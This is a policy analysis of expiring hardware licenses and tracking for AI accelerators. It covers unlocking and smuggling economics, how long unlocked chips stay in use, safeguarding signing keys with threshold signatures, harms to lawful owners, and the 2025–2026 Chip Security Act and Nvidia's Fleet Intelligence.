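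China also makes its own accelerators, which no foreign authorizer can switch off. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, though only by rated performance, which may overstate what the chips achieve. Total capacity is still limited. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Domestic chips reduce the value of unlocking foreign ones but do not eliminate it.

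Finally, a buyer can rent chips. Epoch AI notes that US rules generally let Chinese customers use data centers outside China, subject to restrictions on the purpose and checks against sanctions lists. At an illustrative $2 per hour, running a rented chip continuously costs $17,520 a year. The rent would take almost four years to reach $68,750, and it would include electricity and the building. But the cloud company knows who its customer is and can end the contract, so a government preparing to break a treaty would not want to depend on rented chips.

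These substitutes exist because most of the world's chips have no locks. A treaty that required locks on all new accelerators worldwide would gradually remove most of the substitutes, and the value of an unlocked chip would rise, possibly far above the market price. O'Gara and colleagues point out that secretly evading the rules could bring a significant military advantage as well as an economic one. A government that expected such an advantage would not judge the cost of unlocking chips by what smugglers charge.

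Petrie and Aarne think a flexHEG is secure enough if breaking it costs more than it is worth to most actors in most circumstances. As a precedent, they cite the Biological Weapons Convention, whose inspections they say raised the cost of secret violations. The example is discouraging because the convention has no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons program after joining it.

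The cost that deters an attacker also changes over time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models actors who compare the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. Export controls and similar tools mainly affect actors for whom the two are nearly equal. As hardware and algorithms improve, the cost falls and acquisition becomes worthwhile for more actors, even if the policy stays the same. Sytsma concludes that such tools delay acquisition for a limited time.

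The same thing would happen with locked chips. If better algorithms let an owner do with 2,048 chips what once took 8,000, the owner in the first example would have to attack only 2,560 chips, and his total bill would fall from $550 million to $290 million. Each usable chip would cost him more, about $141,000, because the development cost would be spread over fewer chips, but the finished model, which is what he is paying for, would cost much less.

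### How long the unlocked chips will last

Locks on new chips don't affect chips already sold. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantees would displace chips without them in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer begins work. They add one to four years for redesign to the 2.7 to 3.9 years for which older chips stay useful. If a manufacturer began in January 2027, the older chips would be displaced between late 2030 and the end of 2034. CNAS's development estimate, plus the four years that Ansari cites for widespread deployment, gives a similar total of 5.5 to 8 years.

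Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, because companies plan to build huge data centers between 2025 and 2030 and may still be using them well after that. No chipmaker appears to have announced a redesign that would build flexHEGs into its chips, so it no longer looks possible to have built-in versions ready by then. Petrie and Aarne think a firmware update or parts added to existing accelerators could be ready in two to four years if integration proved straightforward, but these would offer weaker protection.

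The displacement estimate relies on Epoch AI's data on Nvidia chips, whose total computing power grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019. Nvidia's Volta generation fits the estimate well. Volta chips supplied 93 percent of total computing power when the next generation, Ampere, appeared in the data in spring 2020, and 11 percent by early 2023.

More recent figures suggest that displacement could be slightly faster. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter, across all makers, has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Suppose every new chip had a lock, no old chips were retired, and old chips stopped mattering at the frontier once they supplied 10 percent of total capacity. Displacement would then take 2.8 years if total capacity grew 2.3-fold a year, and 2.5 years if it grew 2.5-fold. Adding the same one to four years for the redesign to the 2.5 years gives a total of 3.5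 to 6.5 years. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, displacement alone would take 5.7 years. Petrie and Aarne warn that the growth may not continue past 2030, because AI would start to need a significant fraction of the world's electricity.

Sales figures can also make old chips seem to go out of use faster than they do. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, January 2026) reported that the H100 had fallen below 10 percent of Nvidia's AI revenue, while the newer B300 brought in most of it. But according to IFP, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters in December 2025 still mainly used the H100's generation, which had been on the market for about three years.

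Old chips keep working even as their share of total computing power shrinks. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Volta chips fell by only about a quarter between early 2022 and the end of 2024. Most of their decline in share came from the arrival of newer chips. An owner who needs a fixed amount of computing, for example to repeat a training run that was impressive in 2025, can keep using unlocked chips long after the frontier has advanced. The world's stock of AI chips had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s by January 2026, so 10,000 H100s would be less than 0.07 percent of it.

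Governments could pay to replace the old chips early, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts the cost of replacing 4 million H100s at $120 billion. Governments would also have to find the chips, and people who bought smuggled ones would not hand them in.

All these estimates assume that every major chipmaker adopts the lock. Locking only Nvidia's chips would not be enough. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU accelerators, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is about three times Epoch's central estimate for all the AI chips smuggled into China through 2025.

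## Who issues the licenses, and what has been adopted

Chipmakers, buyers and governments would accept expiring licenses only if they trusted the authorizer. The authorizer has to protect its private key from theft and loss.

A thief with the signing key could sign a license for any chip that trusts that key, and the authorizer might not notice, because a chip accepts a forged license without contacting anyone. The theft would be hard to undo. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites, and issued false certificates for Google and others. Browser makers released updates that stopped trusting DigiNotar, and users had good reason to install them. A chip owner with a stolen key would refuse such an update. If the chip holds the public key in its wiring, as in Petrie's 2025 design, no update could change it.

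If a fire, a software error or a saboteur destroyed the only copy of the signing key, nobody could sign another license. With weekly licenses and a three-day reserve, owners would have between three and ten days before their chips stopped. Chips with the public key in their wiring would never run again. Losing a million of them, at $30,000 each, would be a $30 billion loss.

### Splitting the key

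Backup copies reduce the risk of losing the key, but each copy is another that a thief could steal. Threshold signatures get around this by splitting the private key into shares so that, for example, any three of five holders can produce a signature together, but two can't. The result looks like any other signature, so the chip needs no extra circuitry. Petrie's suggestion of requiring signatures from several regulators could also work with separate keys, but each chip would then have to check several signatures.

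The table compares the options, assuming for illustration that each holder has a 1 percent chance per year of having their key or share stolen and a 1 percent chance of losing it.

| Arrangement | A thief can sign | Nobody can sign |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1% | 1% |
| Five holders, each with a full copy | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Five holders, who must all sign | 1 in 10 billion | 4.9% |
| Any three of five holders | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |

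These figures assume that the risks are independent. But all five holders might store their shares in the same model of device. If that model had a 0.1 percent chance of a fatal flaw, the flaw would be 100 times as likely to expose a three-of-five key as separate thefts from three holders. A government that could give orders to three of the holders could also get the key without stealing any shares.

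ICANN, which coordinates the internet's system of names, has long guarded a comparable key. The key certifies the top of the system that lets computers detect forged internet addresses. ICANN keeps it in tamper-responsive devices at two American sites, and several volunteers from different countries have to be present whenever ICANN signs. In February 2020 a signing was a few days late because a safe would not open, but this did no harm because ICANN signs months ahead. That April, during the pandemic, it signed nine months' worth of records at once instead of the usual three.

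A license authorizer couldn't issue licenses far in advance, because an owner could still use them after being refused new ones. With a million chips to renew daily, it would also have to sign many times a second, too fast for officials to approve each license by hand. But if a computer signs automatically, a hacker who can send it requests can get licenses without stealing the signing key.

One solution would be to combine each day's approved licenses into a tree of hashes. The officials would check the list and sign only the hash at the top of the tree. With a million licenses, each chip would need that signature and about 20 hashes to confirm that its license was on the list. Chips would wait up to a day for each license and would have to run a slightly more complicated check.

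### Batches, backups and couriers

Petrie's separate keys for different batches of chips limit the damage from one stolen key but don't reduce the average loss. If a single key protects every chip and has a 1 percent chance of being stolen each year, there is a 1 percent chance of losing control of all the chips. With ten keys in separate vaults, each with the same risk, the chance that at least one is stolen rises to 9.6 percent, but each stolen key frees only a tenth of the chips. The average loss is 1 percent of the chips per year in both cases.

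The authorizer would also have to decide which chips share a key. If each country's chips had their own key, a thief who stole it could unlock every chip in that country. If chips with different keys were mixed before sale, most of each owner's chips would stay locked after a key was stolen.

A chip could also trust a reserve key, which the authorizer would split up and store in case it lost the main one. This would protect honest owners if the main key were destroyed, but it would do little if that key were stolen, because the chips would still accept it.

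Network failures are easier to deal with, because a courier can carry the messages. If a data center had 100,000 chips, each with 1,000 security blocks that need their own licenses, the blocks' nonces would take up about 1.6 gigabytes and the returning signatures about 6.4 gigabytes. Both would fit on a memory stick.

If chips use stored counters, the authorizer could also sign emergency licenses in advance and leave them with a neutral country, which would release them if the authorizer's office stopped working. This wouldn't work for chips that use random nonces, because the authorizer can't sign a license for a nonce that the chip hasn't generated yet.

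### When lawful owners lose their chips

Systems that depend on renewal can fail without an attack or a deliberate shutdown. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's network software cut off data service on the British mobile network O2 for about a day, affecting more than 30 million people.

An authorizer would also make mistakes. If it reviewed 1,000 owners every week and wrongly refused one application in 10,000, it would cut off about five lawful owners a year. Unlike ordinary chips, theirs would stop running while they disputed the decision with the regulator. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, each day's stoppage would cost the owner of 100,000 chips $4.8 million, not counting the harm to customers who relied on them.

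The need for renewal also gives criminals a new target. If ransomware kept the authorizer's office offline until owners' reserves ran out, the owners' chips would stop, even if the key stayed safe. An employee who could delay applications might demand bribes.

Governments could use the same pressure openly. An authorizer could threaten to refuse renewals unless an owner handed over customer data or the owner's country made concessions in an unrelated trade dispute. The threat might work even if the authorizer never carried it out, because an owner with ten days of computing left can't wait months for a court.

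The law could require a month's notice before any refusal to renew a license, or let owners keep renewing while they appealed. But owners who break the rules would get the extra time too. On the illustrative figures used earlier, 100,000 chips could do about 25 times the AI Act's threshold amount of training computation in 30 days. Slowing chips down instead of stopping them would not keep a large business running. Lawful owners therefore have good reason to resist a short renewal period.

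### China's questions about the H20

The dispute over remote control of chips became public in July 2025, when China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20. Nvidia made this reduced-performance accelerator for the Chinese market under US export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and American experts' claims that Nvidia had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. It published no evidence that the H20 had tracking or remote shutdown features. According to Transformer, the American tracking legislation appears to have added to the Chinese concerns.

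Nvidia answered that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors, and its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a post that they never should. His main reason was that a permanent hardware control would be a single weak point that hackers and hostile governments could exploit and the chip's owner couldn't remove. He also warned that it would damage trust in American technology. He didn't object to optional software that the customer controls, such as a feature for finding or wiping a lost phone.

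Nvidia's precedent was the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the US government a way to listen to private calls. Matt Blaze, an AT&T researcher, showed that users could keep the encryption and shut the government out, because the chip checked the government's access field with only a 16-bit code, which a false field would pass about once in 65,536 tries. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, which opposes the Chip Security Act, dates the discovery to 1994 but describes nearly the opposite problem, a major flaw that let unauthorized people in through the backdoor. It also says that only one commercial phone ever included the chip. Clipper therefore supports two objections to expiring licenses: customers may refuse to buy a chip that someone else controls, and those who do buy it may defeat the control.

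Nvidia's security argument is weaker against an expiring license than against an ordinary kill switch. A licensed chip doesn't accept an "off" command, so a hacker can't shut it down by sending one, and a thief who steals the signing key can only keep chips running. To shut chips down, an attacker has to block renewals until the allowances run out. Nvidia's argument about trust is equally strong in both cases, since the buyer still depends on someone else for permission.

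In *The Chip Security Act*, the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, answers Nvidia and other critics of chip tracking by pointing out that a location check doesn't affect a chip's operation, so a chip moved to another country would keep computing. Supporters of expiring licenses can't give the same answer, because an expiring license is meant to stop such a chip.

### Three ways to make control more acceptable

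If a chipmaker published the design of its license circuit, a foreign buyer could check it for hidden commands. The buyer would still have to open some chips to confirm that they matched the design. Publishing the design also can't reassure a buyer about powers it openly gives the authorizer.

Several states could share control of the signing key. If any *k* of *n* states can issue a license, then *n* − *k* + 1 states can block one by refusing to sign. With two rivals, requiring both signatures lets either shut down the other's chips, while requiring only one lets each license its own chips, so the scheme restrains neither.

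Adding a third state and requiring any two of the three signatures would solve part of this problem, because neither rival could then issue or block a license alone. But each rival would have to trust the third state to resist pressure from the other, including in a war. Few countries would seem neutral to both the United States and China, and whichever one they chose would become a target for bribery and espionage.

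If two states must both sign each license, the threat of retaliation may deter either from refusing. This deterrent works best when both have similar numbers of locked chips. A state that had secretly learned to unlock its own chips, or that had plenty of domestic chips without locks, could refuse to sign and lose little if the other retaliated.

A government could require licenses only for chips sold to countries with a high risk of smuggling, and allow unlocked chips to be sold everywhere else. This would spare most lawful owners, but the chosen countries would see that the authorizer thought it might cut them off, a risk American buyers wouldn't face.

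### Why a state might refuse licensed chips

A licensed chip is worth less to a state that expects to be cut off. Suppose a chip is useful for four years, and the state expects a 20 percent chance at the start of each year that the authorizer will stop renewing the license. On average, the state would get about 2.4 years of use from the chip. An unlocked domestic chip with 60 percent of the performance would do about the same amount of work over four years.

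*Action Alert* (2026), published by FDD Action, a group that supports export controls, quotes former US official Chris McGuire as saying that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's. At that ratio, a buyer who cared only about the average amount of computing work would prefer the licensed chip unless the chance of a cutoff was above about 55 percent a year. McGuire expected the gap to widen to seventeen times by 2027, so a buyer who refused the licensed chip would give up even more computing power.

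But a government would care about more than the average. It would be most likely to lose its licenses during a crisis, when it needed its chips most, and the threat might influence its decisions long before that. It would also want to support its own chipmakers, who would lose a sale for every licensed chip it imported. According to press reports, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20 in August 2025, shortly after questioning Nvidia, although the chip had no known license or off-switch.

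Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman, compares new controls on AI chips to a 1998 measure in which Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of the American rules. The former congressman, who voted for the measure, now thinks new chip controls would have a similar effect. He reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

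The satellite example shows that buyers will avoid a supplier's restrictions if they have an adequate alternative. McGuire's figures suggest that buyers of AI chips had much worse alternatives, at least for the most demanding work. CAIS Action Fund adds that controls can also increase sales, because a government that can detect smuggling may allow more exports to countries it would otherwise have restricted. That benefit is plausible for a friendly country that expects to keep its access, but much smaller for China, which the controls are meant to keep out.

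### From a boot lock to a tracking bill

Congress considered something close to an expiring license before it settled on tracking. In May 2025 Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, planned a bill that would have regulators write rules for tracking exported AI chips and for stopping chips from booting if they weren't properly licensed under US export controls. "Licensed" meant having legal permission from the Commerce Department. A chip would have needed some technical way to check that permission, such as a signed message, but would not necessarily have had to renew it.

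That month, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025), and Foster and the Republican Bill Huizenga led a House version. The Senate bill required every covered chip to have location verification before export, starting within 180 days. Exporters would have to tell the Commerce Department if they had credible information that a chip had moved, changed hands or been tampered with.

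Cotton's text kept little of the boot lock. It would have required the Commerce Secretary to study further mechanisms within a year, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, and to mandate any he judged appropriate within another two years. That could have led to off-switches without another vote in Congress.

Trade associations objected even to the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the "burdensome" requirements and study their feasibility first, Transformer reported. In March 2026 the committee approved a revised version of the bill by 42 votes to 0, according to the online bill tracker FastDemocracy (*Chip Security Act*, 2025).

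Huizenga offered a version of the text as an amendment to the annual defense bill in June 2026. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) omits the earlier request that the Secretary study ways of modifying illicitly acquired chips. It gives Commerce a year to require a mechanism to verify whether an exported chip has reached a forbidden destination. On-site audits, certificates from a trusted American company that controls the chips, and location checks using signal delays would all qualify. An operator could therefore comply without changing its chips or connecting them to a network.

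The amendment also says that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This clause doesn't ban chipmakers from installing a kill switch, and another clause preserves whatever powers the Secretary has under existing export law. CAIS Action Fund therefore overstates the provision when it says the Act "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms.

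Commerce's final rule could require a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still where it should be, after allowing time for repairs. The failed check would not stop the chip from computing.

The amendment doesn't apply to chips inside the United States, and the Secretary could waive its requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and he met several other conditions. It doesn't direct him to require location mechanisms that need physical changes to the hardware, so it is a poor basis for mandating security blocks or enclosures. It also calls for an estimate of what it would cost to defeat each mechanism at scale, which would be a useful public test of claims about any chip lock.

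The final defense bill took longer to settle. The House-passed version lacked comparable chip provisions, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). In November, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that the Senate version included the Chip Security Act, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it. Industry executives warned that mandatory tracking would discourage exports, according to *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* (Hindustan Times).

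On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put the Chip Security Act in the final defense authorization package. Maggie Eastland reported the approval for Bloomberg and wrote that the Act had undergone "minimal changes", according to unnamed people familiar with the talks. As of December 4, negotiators had not released the package and Congress had not passed it. Passage looked likely, since Congress has passed a defense authorization bill every year for half a century. The final wording may differ from Huizenga's amendment, but Eastland also describes a requirement for location tracking or inventory monitoring, not for disabling chips.

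### What Nvidia now requires

Nvidia had meanwhile moved toward tracking chips on its own. In December 2025, TRT World reported that Nvidia had built an optional software service that could estimate a chip's location. By November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud providers in Southeast Asia reportedly had to join the service, called Fleet Intelligence, to become official Nvidia partners. Partners get preferred access to Nvidia's chips.

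On November 30 Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies that specialize in AI to use Fleet Intelligence to show US auditors which chips they had and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the service already covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs, and that Nvidia also planned to visit customers after delivery. Even if each of those GPUs did the work of three H100s, they would amount to only 2 percent of the world's stock of AI chips in January 2026.

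Fleet Intelligence is an open-source program that runs on the customer's server and sends readings from the GPUs to a cloud service run by Nvidia. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says that the program only reads data. It works with the H100's generation and the two later ones, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but includes signed attestation only for those two. An owner might therefore be able to hide an H100 by falsifying what the program sends, without extracting a key from the chip.

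TecnoAndroid adds that Nvidia had given no date for the requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company had disclosed no penalty for ignoring it. The obvious penalty would be to refuse further sales, which would worry a growing cloud company but not a smuggler who already has the chips.

The requirement partly departs from Nvidia's 2025 position. Reber had defended software that the customer chooses and controls, but some customers now have to run Nvidia's software as a condition of doing business. The program only reads data, so Nvidia can still say it has not installed a kill switch.

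### Tracking is not licensing

The two measures that the United States and Nvidia have come closest to adopting have different effects from an expiring license when an owner stops cooperating.

| | Chip Security Act, June 2026 text | Fleet Intelligence | Expiring license |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner provides | An audit, certificate or location check | Readings from the server | A request for each new license |
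| If the owner provides nothing | Commerce may receive a report | Nvidia has announced no penalty | The authorizer issues no license |
| Effect on the chip | None | None | It halts or slows when its allowance runs out |

No law in force appears to require expiring licenses for AI chips, and no accelerator on the market is known to need one. The nearest commercial example is Nvidia's software for sharing a GPU among virtual machines, which borrows a license from a server for a limited time and restricts performance if it can't renew the license. But the license covers only the software, so an owner who runs the GPU without that software keeps the chip's full speed.

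If Congress passes the Chip Security Act as Huizenga wrote it, the Commerce Secretary will have two years to assess stronger mechanisms, including ways to prevent unauthorized use, and up to two more years to require them if he chooses. He could study expiring licenses, but the Act would not direct him to require them, and a requirement on this timetable might not arrive until the end of 2030.
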